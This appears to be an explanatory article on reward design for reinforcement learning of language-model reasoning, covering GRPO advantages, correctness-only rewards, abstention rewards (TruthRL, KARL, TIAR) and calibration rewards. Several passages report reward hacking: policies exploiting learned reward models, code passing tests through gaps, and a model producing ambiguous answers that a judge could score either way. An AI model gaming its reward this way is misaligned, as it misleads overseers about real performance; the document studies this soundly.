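# Reward design for language-model reasoning beyond binary correctness

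## How models are trained to reason with a correct-or-incorrect reward

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge collection of documents. Developers then train it further for particular uses. Since early 2025, much of this later training has aimed to improve reasoning, the working that a model writes out before it answers a question in mathematics, programming or science. The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model samples answers to a question, a program checks and scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The simplest score is the correctness-only reward, or binary reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for everything else. It gives no separate credit for intermediate steps, a short or unusual solution, or an admission of doubt.

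Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the method under that name in *Tulu 3*. They started from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate reward model, trained on people's preferences, scores each answer. They kept the objective but replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer.

### The training loop

One pass through the training loop begins with a question from a training set, such as a competition problem with a known numerical answer. The model samples several responses, called rollouts, each containing reasoning and a final answer. The rollouts differ because the model draws every token at random from its probabilities. Researchers call the model a policy in this setting, meaning a probability distribution over the answers it may give to a question. A program then assigns each rollout a reward by comparing its final answer with the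 stored one or, for code, by running the rollout's program against tests.

The training algorithm converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout scored than a baseline. It then updates the model's parameters to make a rollout's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The larger the advantage in either direction, the stronger the update. The algorithm then moves on to new questions.

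What the loop tries to maximise is the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

Here x is a question from the training set, y is a rollout from the policy with parameters θ, and r is the reward. When a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the expected reward on a question is the probability of answering it correctly, so J is the model's average accuracy on a single attempt. Many developers subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model that training started with. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) omit this penalty in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They argue that it served to keep the policy in the region where a learned reward model is accurate, and that a rule-based checker's accuracy isn't limited to such a region.

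The baseline can come from more than one place. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward, and clips each update so that the policy cannot move far in one step. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, objected that the value model is typically about as large as the policy, and that it has to learn a prediction for every token when the reward usually arrives only at the last one. Their replacement, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), keeps the clipping and drops the value model. It samples a group of rollouts for the same question and measures each against the others:

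Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token of rollout i receives the same advantage Aᵢ. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts per question and scored them with a learned reward model. Other developers later used GRPO with a checking program instead.

### Two groups worked through

If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(2 × 6)/8, or 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The two larger positive advantages balance the six smaller negative ones. Some developers use rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The mean is then −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.866, but the advantages are the same.

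If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *Structure Over Scale* (2026) does. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the eight rollouts.

Unanimous groups, in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong, are common. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the chance of a unanimous group of size G as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that the model solves the question. At a success rate of one in twenty and a group size of eight, that is about 66%. The paper applies the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with solve rates from 64 attempts each by Llama-3.1-8B, and finds that 44% of problems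 would give no signal at a group size of eight and 17% at 64. About 11% of the problems were solved in all 64 attempts or in none, and for those the formula predicts no signal at any group size. The solve rates come from one fixed model, so they show the scale of the problem at a single moment. In a simulated training run, the share of unanimous groups rose as the policy mastered more questions. One remedy, a GRPO variant called DAPO, discards unanimous groups and samples replacements, which required 3.5 times as many samples in that simulation.

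Another way to get a signal from such a group is to make its members' rewards differ. A shaped reward can do this by adding a term or scale to the correctness reward to favour some other property of the answer. Suppose four rollouts are all correct, and a developer ranks them by some secondary quality and gives them rewards of 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. The mean is 0.985 and the standard deviation is about 0.0112, so the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

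Under GRPO, a reward difference of a few hundredths can have a large effect, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the difference. The fourth answer is correct, but GRPO pushes it down more than twice as strongly as each wrong answer in the group of eight. Reducing the bonus unit to one thousandth doesn't help, because the numerators and the standard deviation both shrink tenfold and the advantages stay the same. The effect fades only when the unit is about as small as the constant in the denominator.

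Adding four wrong answers, each with reward 0, to the same group gives the correct answers +1.03, +1.01, +0.99 and +0.97 and the wrong ones about −1.00. The bonus therefore has little effect when a group contains both correct and wrong answers, as its designer presumably intended, but it determines the whole update once the model reliably solves the question.

Summing several rewards also loses information. *G3PO* (2026) cites a finding that GRPO can give different combinations of rewards identical advantages. For example, two rollouts with total rewards of 0 and 1 get advantages of −1 and +1, and so do two rollouts with totals of 0 and 2. A method called GDPO normalises each reward separately to avoid this.

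### The dispute over the division

Liu and colleagues proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division, along with a second division by the length of the response. The four correct answers above would then have advantages between +0.015 and −0.015, compared with +0.75 for a correct answer in the group of eight, and the size of the bonus would again affect the advantages.

Their own objection was that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed, because the rewards on those questions have a small spread. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, uses a group split 7–1 as its example and says the formula responds most strongly to questions that are almost decided. That is true of the one rollout that differs from the rest, whose advantage is about 2.65 in size, but not of the group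 as a whole. Bay and Yearick prove that, with two-valued rewards and ignoring clipping, the GRPO update on a question equals the group's standard deviation times the contrast between its correct and incorrect rollouts. An even split therefore still has a larger multiplier than a 7–1 split, 0.5 against 0.33. Without the division, the multipliers would be 0.25 and 0.11, so the division only narrows the relative gap between evenly split and nearly settled questions.

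Whether that is harmful depends on the goal. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B, Dr. GRPO preserved accuracy and made incorrect responses substantially shorter. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to express uncertainty faithfully, and removing the division raised its main score by 0.06. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, however, the division helped on hard questions. The quarter of questions that started out hardest reached a mean solve rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Their simulated policy had one adjustable number per question and no language model, so this is evidence about the arithmetic more than about training in practice.

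### Why developers chose correctness alone

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025, set the pattern for this kind of training. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) applied GRPO directly to a base model, without first training it to imitate worked examples. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

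DeepSeek-AI's reward gave equal weight to the correctness of the final answer and to a format term for putting the reasoning between designated tags. Once every rollout in a group follows the format, the format term adds the same amount to each reward, and subtracting the group mean removes it. DeepSeek-AI's description of the signal as based solely on the correctness of final answers is therefore very nearly right.

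DeepSeek-AI decided against using a learned reward model, mainly because of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to promote. A reward model is a neural network with errors of its own, and a heavily optimised policy tends to exploit them. In the first version of their report, quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek-AI wrote that this "may" happen at scale. In the later version, they described it as something they had observed. The full R1 model still needed reward models for helpfulness and safety, because no program can check those. DeepSeek-AI used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer exposure could lead to hacking.

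Checkers were also chosen because they take less work to build and maintain. A learned judge needs preference data, training, and retraining as the policy changes, whereas a checker for mathematics needs a stored answer and a comparison rule. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) credits the binary reward with reducing hacking and avoiding large-scale human annotation. The approach works only where answers can be checked automatically. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists symbolic mathematics, unit tests for code, formal proofs, database lookups and the results of games. It also notes that an answer can still pass the check without being right, as when a program exploits gaps in its tests.

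Many groups then tried to reproduce DeepSeek's result, most of them with variants of PPO or GRPO (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*). Researchers are still using two-valued rewards at the end of 2026. *Structure Over Scale*, from November, uses rewards of 1 and 0. *SWE-Critix* (2026), from October, trains a model to judge whether a coding agent's work will pass its tests, and gives a reward of +1 when the yes-or-no verdict matches the test result and −1 otherwise.

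Developers of large general models tend to combine different kinds of reward. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) combined verifiable rewards with the model's own grading of its answers against a rubric. Its successor report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), again refers to verifiable rewards, for tool use, though a verifiable reward is not necessarily binary. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the Qwen2.5-Math models were trained with a binary reward added to a reward model's score.

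Shaped rewards also appeared early. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek-AI added a reward term for R1 equal to the share of words in the target language. The text became more readable, but performance fell slightly. For a research agent, Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* scaled the reward instead of adding a term. In a correct run of T steps, step i receives r × γ^(T − i), where r is the outcome reward and γ is a decay factor. If r were 1 and γ were 0.95, the first step would receive 0.63 in a ten-step success and 0.38 in a twenty-step one, so the scaling favours shorter routes.

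### One attempt or many

Judging any of these rewards takes a measure of success, and the choice of measure affects the verdict. Pass@1 is accuracy on a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Drawing exactly k answers gives a noisy figure, so Zhu and colleagues use a standard estimator: draw n answers per question, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and average

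1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

over the questions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the group of eight with two correct answers, this gives 0.25 at k = 1 and 0.79 at k = 4.

Two policies can have the same pass@1 but very different pass@4. A policy that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest scores 50% on both measures. A policy that solves every question half the time also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@4 is about 94%. Both policies have the same expected reward J, so a correctness-only reward does not favor the second.

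A correct-or-incorrect reward also gives a wrong guess and "I don't know" the same lower value, and hence the same advantage, so a model can gain by guessing but cannot lose (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *TruthRL*). Training on this reward can also narrow the range of solutions a model produces. When a model is allowed several attempts at the same question, it can keep submitting an answer that has already failed.

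## Why guessing pays, and what a reward for abstaining changes

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero, so guessing earns slightly more on average under a correctness-only reward.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining never maximises a model's expected score under 0/1 grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Some answer must be correct, so at least one has a probability above zero, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always scores zero. Access to a search engine doesn't change the result, because the model must still choose between guessing and abstaining whenever a search fails to settle the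 question.

### The threshold for answering

Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention earn r and a wrong answer cost c. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − c(1 − p) on average. This exceeds r when

p > (r + c)/(1 + c)

The right-hand side is the threshold for answering. With the correctness-only reward, r and c are both 0, so the threshold is 0. It is still 0 if a correct answer gets +1 and everything else gets −1, because r is then −1 and c is 1. A penalty for errors therefore discourages guessing only if abstentions don't receive the same penalty.

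Kalai and colleagues proposed a penalty of c = t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer and a score of r = 0 for "I don't know". With these values, the confidence threshold for answering is exactly t. An examiner who wants answers only above 50% confidence should deduct 1 point per error. For 75% the deduction is 3 points (the 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2), and for 90% it is 9.

Scoring errors 0 and abstentions t gives the same threshold, t, without a penalty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, revised version in *Nature*, April 2026) shows that the two schemes differ only by a shift and a change of scale. GRPO removes both when it normalises rewards within a group, so it would compute the same advantages from either scheme. Under Dr. GRPO, which removes only the shift, the penalty version would produce updates ten times as large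 at t = 0.9.

A threshold describes the best policy for a model with an exact estimate of its own chance of being right. Real models have only rough estimates and learn from small groups of samples, so training can produce a policy that differs noticeably from the one that maximizes expected reward.

### How benchmarks reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues write mainly about evaluation. They trace hallucinations, plausible falsehoods stated with confidence, to two stages of development. Pretraining produces them because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they argue, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but developers choose data, algorithms and finished models largely by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks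 score both abstentions and errors as zero.

Kalai and colleagues checked how common this was in ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards in mid-2025, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade responses out of ten, and its rubric could still score an abstention (3 or 4) below a fair answer with factual errors (5 or 6). They concluded that adding more specialised hallucination tests would do little while the main leaderboards rewarded guessing.

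Two OpenAI models illustrate how much accuracy can hide. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported these results:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini is two points more accurate than the other model but makes nearly three times as many errors. The two models tie when the penalty for each error is about 0.04 of a point, which corresponds to a threshold of 4%. Any larger penalty reverses the ranking, so anyone who cares about errors even slightly should prefer the other model.

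Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the scoring rule in the question, as some examination boards do. India's JEE, the American Mathematics Competitions and, in earlier years, the SAT have penalized wrong answers or given credit for blanks. In the 2026 version of their paper, they call such questions "open rubric" and test them on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. To reduce hallucinations, they have each model answer twice and abstain if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

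On ordinary SimpleQA questions, the procedure reduced errors but also lowered the accuracy of all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 37% to 34% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the prompt stated a one-point penalty, the procedure raised every model's score, with Gemini's rising from 0.46 to 0.55. It also helped slightly when the prompt told the models that guessing carried no penalty, but that comparison is less clean because the researchers changed the procedure so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

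The same experiment showed considerable overconfidence. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the procedure, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, seems to have held back answers without being asked to, since its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt invited it to guess. These results come from prompting alone, without further training of any of the models.

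Some evaluations now count errors. Kalai and colleagues mention a recent "net score" that gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate beside accuracy on its AA-Omniscience benchmark. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet recorded on the benchmark in April 2026, at 57%, with a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate appears to be the share of the remaining 43% of questions that the model answered anyway, since it is too high to be a share of all questions. Publishing the rate lets readers apply their own penalty for errors, but a ranking by accuracy alone would still favour the model that guesses.

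### Abstention disappears in training

The incentive to guess acts on the model directly in reinforcement learning, rather than through developers' choices as it does with a benchmark. A correctness-only reward gives an abstention the same score as a wrong answer, so neither ever gets a positive advantage. But each time the algorithm reinforces a correct answer, it presumably also reinforces a general habit of answering, which carries over to questions the model can't answer.

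Experiments support this. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with a binary reward on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 6.0% of the test questions and Qwen2.5-7B on 32.5%. After training, both abstained on none. Qwen also abstained less on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems outside the training data, where its abstention rate fell from 5.8% to 0.1%. Wei and colleagues, who developed TruthRL, also found that a binary reward reduced abstention to nearly zero.

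In both sets of experiments, supervised fine-tuning on reference answers, like reinforcement learning, left the models answering everything. Any training in which every example ends with an answer seems to teach a model to always give one.

Those runs used factual questions, so the wider claim that training for mathematical and scientific reasoning weakens abstention rests on other work. Gao and colleagues cite earlier studies, including *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), for the view that standard RLVR makes a model more confident and less likely to abstain. *AbstentionBench: Reasoning LLMs fail on unanswerable questions* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 20 datasets in six categories, including questions with false premises, missing context or no known answer. Pan, Zhao and colleagues report in *TIAR* (2026) that this benchmark showed no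 direct relationship between a model's accuracy and its skill at abstaining. If so, better reasoning alone may not improve a model's judgement about when to abstain.

### TruthRL's three-valued reward

TruthRL, by Wei and colleagues, uses ordinary GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above one half.

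GRPO applies this threshold approximately. A group's mean reward is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group size. An abstention scores 0, so it has a positive advantage exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. If a group of eight contains one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the advantages are about +2.12, −0.71 and +0.71. The algorithm reinforces the correct answer most, but also makes abstaining more likely.

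Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and scored responses with a larger language model as judge. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B when it could read retrieved documents:

| CRAG, with retrieval | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

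The binary reward raised accuracy the most but barely changed the error rate. Adding a separate value for abstention halved the errors and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, removing more than five errors for each correct answer lost. On a harder subset, where almost no method answered correctly, the model trained on the binary reward was wrong nearly every time, while the TruthRL model abstained on 84.5% of questions and was wrong on the rest.

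CRAG was a favourable case, though. On MuSiQue, whose questions need several linked facts, the three-valued reward reduced errors from 73.7% to 15.9% but also reduced accuracy from 26.1% to 15.0%. With retrieval, average accuracy over all four benchmarks was 7.8 points lower than with the binary reward for Llama and 10.3 points lower for Qwen2.5-7B. The models had learned to avoid errors partly by abstaining on questions they would sometimes have answered correctly.

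The choice of 0 for an abstention also matters. Wei and colleagues tried −0.5 and +0.5 as well, which move the theoretical threshold to 25% and 75%:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstention rose with the threshold, as the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues call the neutral reward the best of the three, but they judged all three by accuracy minus error rate, which is the average neutral reward. If each abstention were worth half a point, the +0.5 run would have come out ahead, 51.6 to 49.2.

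They also tried labelling questions in advance. They sampled 256 answers to each training question from the original model, marked the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was correct, and gave a reward of +1 for abstaining on it. Adding these labels to the three-valued reward lowered the main score from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the labels going out of date as the model learned.

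### The abstention trap

Gao and colleagues applied the same +1, 0, −1 reward to NaturalQuestions and got a much worse result. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 38.7% before training to 34.9%, whereas binary training raised it to 56.3%. The model trained with the +1, 0, −1 reward abstained on 53.6% of questions. Accuracy fell early in training at all three batch sizes they tried. With the smallest, 64 questions, the model soon abstained on everything, and learning stopped because all the responses in each group received the same reward.

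They call this the abstention trap. To explain it, they sampled eight responses per question from two untrained models and sorted the groups by the kinds of response they contained. Most of the groups that could affect abstention contained only errors and abstentions. GRPO always favours abstaining in such a group, regardless of the size of the abstention reward. In a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is about +2.65 whether its reward is 0 or −0.9, because normalisation removes the scale of the difference between rewards. Lowering the abstention reward can therefore help only in groups that also contain a correct answer.

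This explains the strong push towards abstaining on hard questions, which is the reward's purpose. It doesn't by itself explain why a model would stop answering easy ones, since always abstaining earns an average of 0, less than the partly trained policy was earning. A likely reason is that "I don't know" is the same phrase for every question, while correct answers differ. Thousands of hard questions reinforce those same few words, which makes the model more likely to use them on questions it could have answered.

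KARL is Gao and colleagues' attempt to avoid the trap, and it has two parts. The first is a reward that depends on the group:

- If any of the eight responses is correct, correct answers earn +1, and errors and abstentions both earn −1.
- If none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and errors earn −1.

The group therefore tests whether the model can currently answer the question, and unlike TruthRL's labels, which are fixed in advance, the result changes as the model does. It also replaces the fixed threshold with one that depends on group size. Suppose that in a group of eight, the other seven rollouts all attempt the question, each with probability p of being right. An abstention earns +1 only if all seven fail, so before normalisation it beats an attempt when (1 − p)⁷ > p, which holds for p below about 20%. The threshold is 32% for groups of four and 13% for groups of sixteen. This fits one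 of the paper's ablations, in which groups of four left the model more cautious and only 32.2% accurate, although going from eight to sixteen brought no further gain.

The new reward does not help with groups that contain only errors and abstentions, where its normalised advantages are identical to TruthRL's. Used alone from the start, it produced 36.0% correct answers and 50.0% abstentions, hardly better than the three-valued reward. Abstention can also reinforce itself under this reward, because the more often the other rollouts abstain, the less likely any of them is to be correct, and the more often an abstention receives +1.

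Two-stage training addresses this. In the first stage, half of the questions use a binary reward, under which groups containing only errors and abstentions produce no update. The other half use the group-dependent reward, which keeps the model abstaining on some questions. The second stage applies the group-dependent reward to all questions and turns persistent errors into abstentions. On NaturalQuestions, the final Llama model answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly, and abstained on 40.6%.

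In the ablations, the results depended heavily on the mixture. Stopping after the first stage left the model more accurate (50.6%) but wrong on 31.4% of questions. Using only the binary reward in the first stage eliminated abstention permanently. By the second stage the model never sampled "I don't know", so the reward had no abstentions to reinforce, and the run finished at 55.5% correct, 44.5% wrong and no abstentions. Training on easy questions, which the original model answered correctly about 90% of the time, also failed to teach abstention, because almost every group contained a correct answer and abstaining was seldom advantageous.

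Gao and colleagues also ran into a form of reward hacking. When a language model judged whether each response was correct, wrong or an abstention, training favoured ambiguous responses that the judge could read as correct if they happened to include the answer and as abstentions if they didn't. They now search for phrases such as "I don't know" first and send only the remaining responses to the judge.

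### Why the two results differ

Both groups tested Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions without retrieval, so their results are fairly directly comparable. The first three rows come from Wei and colleagues and the other four from Gao and colleagues.

| Training data and reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (TruthRL's prompt) | 43.9% | 49.2% | 6.9% |
| CRAG, binary | 47.4% | 52.6% | 0.0% |
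| CRAG, three-valued | 43.8% | 30.9% | 25.3% |
| None (KARL's prompt) | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| NaturalQuestions, binary | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| NaturalQuestions, three-valued | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| NaturalQuestions, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

Accuracy was lower with the three-valued reward than with binary training, by 3.6 points for Wei and colleagues and 21.4 for Gao and colleagues. Most of the gap between these results comes from the binary runs. Binary training on CRAG added only 3.5 points on NaturalQuestions, while training on NaturalQuestions itself added 17.6. Compared with the untrained model, the three-valued reward lowered accuracy by 0.1 points for Wei and colleagues and 3.8 for Gao and colleagues. The results therefore differ mainly in the gains that the three-valued reward may prevent, since it removed comparatively little of the models' initial accuracy.

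Maximizing the reward also means losing some correct answers. With a threshold of one half, a model should decline a question it would get right 30% of the time, giving up 30 correct answers in every hundred attempts to avoid 70 errors. A model that starts out right on about 40% of questions will have many like that. However, the total abstention at the smallest batch size does not maximize the reward.

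Other differences between the experiments may explain that collapse. Gao and colleagues allowed no written reasoning on these questions and capped responses at 64 tokens, so the model had to decide almost at once whether to answer. Wei and colleagues' models reasoned before answering, and in the CRAG results above they also had documents. Batch size alone can't be responsible, because Pan and colleagues trained with the three-valued reward on CRAG, using the same batch size of 64 and group size of eight, and reported no collapse, though they stopped after 20 steps and had 656 training questions. No two of these runs differ in only one respect, so the relative importance of data, reasoning and length of training is still unknown.

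The results also depend on the base model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.0% of NaturalQuestions after three-valued training and answered 11.9% correctly, half its accuracy before training. Accuracy was 26.3% with KARL and 37.0% with binary training. KARL recovered a little over half of the accuracy gap between the three-valued and binary rewards on Qwen, and much less than half on Llama. The claim in their abstract that KARL works "without sacrificing accuracy" is therefore true only in comparison with the untrained model.

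### Adjusting the reward to the difficulty of the question

TIAR, which Pan and colleagues introduced in May 2026, starts from the complaint that TruthRL pays the same for every abstention, whether the question is easy or nearly impossible. It uses the group to estimate difficulty on a sliding scale. Let p̂ be the share of correct answers among the responses that attempted the question. An attempt is then worth 2p̂ − 1 on average under TruthRL's reward, and Pan and colleagues propose paying the negative of that for an abstention:

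reward for abstaining = 1 − 2p̂

This runs from +1 when every attempt fails, through 0 when half succeed, to −1 when all of them do.

A model that maximises expected reward still has a fixed threshold of one half under a variable reward, although Pan and colleagues argue otherwise. Abstaining beats attempting when 1 − 2p̂ > 2p̂ − 1, which happens when p̂ is below one half. The variable reward only doubles the difference in expected reward between the two choices.

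TIAR makes this adjustment after computing advantages from the ordinary three-valued reward, by adding 1 − 2p̂ to the advantages of the abstentions. In the earlier group of one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, p̂ is 1/6, so each abstention's advantage rises from 0.71 to 1.37 and the others stay the same. Changing the abstention reward instead also changes the group's mean and standard deviation, which on hard questions weakens the signal for the rare correct answer. When Pan and colleagues tried this, average accuracy fell by 0.76 points and abstention F1 rose by only 0.15. (Abstention F1 combines the share of the model's abstentions that were warranted with the share of questions calling for abstention on which it abstained.)

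In a group of only errors and abstentions, TIAR adds a full point to the abstentions' advantage, which is already positive. This strengthens the push toward abstaining that Gao and colleagues blame for the trap. TIAR also can't get the model out of the trap, because when every response in a group abstains, there are no attempts from which to estimate p̂. Pan and colleagues didn't test this in their short runs on CRAG.

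TIAR's measured gains are small. On AbstentionBench, the Llama model trained with TIAR had a higher abstention F1 than the TruthRL version on 17 of 31 datasets, with nearly the same average accuracy (72.6% against 72.7%). The headline result, the best F1 in five of six categories, includes ties and counts a win on either of two base models. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, had agreed with human annotators 82.3% of the time. Weakening the adjustment to 0.3 of its full strength made results worse than having no adjustment, while 0.5 was competitive, a pattern that could easily be noise between runs.

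### What a needless "I don't know" costs

A model can eliminate errors by refusing every question, so a low error rate means little unless we also know how many correct answers the model gave up. Out of 1,000 questions from NaturalQuestions, the binary-trained Llama in Gao and colleagues' experiments would answer 563 correctly and 437 incorrectly. Training with KARL would change those counts to 427 and 167, and training with the three-valued reward would change them to 349 and 115. Switching from the binary reward to KARL would lose 136 correct answers and avoid 270 wrong ones, raising the share of given answers that are correct from 56% to 72%.

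Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much an error harms that person. If a correct answer is worth 1 and an abstention is worth 0, the binary model is best when an error subtracts less than about 0.5, KARL is best between 0.5 and 1.5, and the three-valued model, which Gao and colleagues present as a failure, is best above 1.5. Their reliability score, which combines the three rates, ranks KARL first at 66.8, against 59.8 and 56.3 for the other two, but it assumes one particular weighting of errors.

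The harm from a wrong answer varies widely between uses. Kalai and colleagues contrast inventing an acronym's expansion with inventing a lift's weight limit. Abstaining can also be dangerous. Pan and colleagues warn that a medical model might withhold life-saving information it has. A user with no other source loses more from an abstention than one who can look the answer up.

No fixed reward can suit all of these people. Pan and colleagues describe a method from Wu and colleagues (2026) in which the user states a risk level t between 0 and 1, and the training reward is 2t − 1 for an abstention, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an error. With these values, the formula gives a threshold of exactly t, so one model could learn to answer more or less cautiously on request. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so the developer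 still has to choose a default.

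## Rewards for accurately stated confidence

A model that either answers or abstains has already applied a confidence threshold. If it instead gives each answer with the probability that the answer is right, readers can apply their own threshold. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct.

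When the reward depends only on correctness, a model's stated confidence doesn't affect its score, so nothing keeps it accurate. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with such a reward on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several passages. The trained model gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 0.9 and 1.0, but only 63% of them were right.

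### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error is the usual measure of how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into bins, commonly ten, by stated confidence and take the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 42 are right, and 40 answers at 50%, of which 20 are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.12.

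A model can have a low calibration error even when its stated confidence is uninformative. A model that is right 62% of the time and states 62% confidence for every answer has an error of zero, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers to trust. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

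The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The model that always outputs 62% would score about 0.24. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probability. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is another.

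### How RLCR works

Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a Brier term from the correctness reward. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

reward = z − (q − z)²

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
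| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

Let p be the true chance that the answer is right. The expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. Any misstatement lowers the expected reward by the square of its size. When q equals p, the expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, which is less than p² for any answer with some chance of being right.

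However, RLCR gives less incentive to improve accuracy on hard questions than on easy ones. Raising the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03. Under a correctness-only reward, either improvement adds 0.1.

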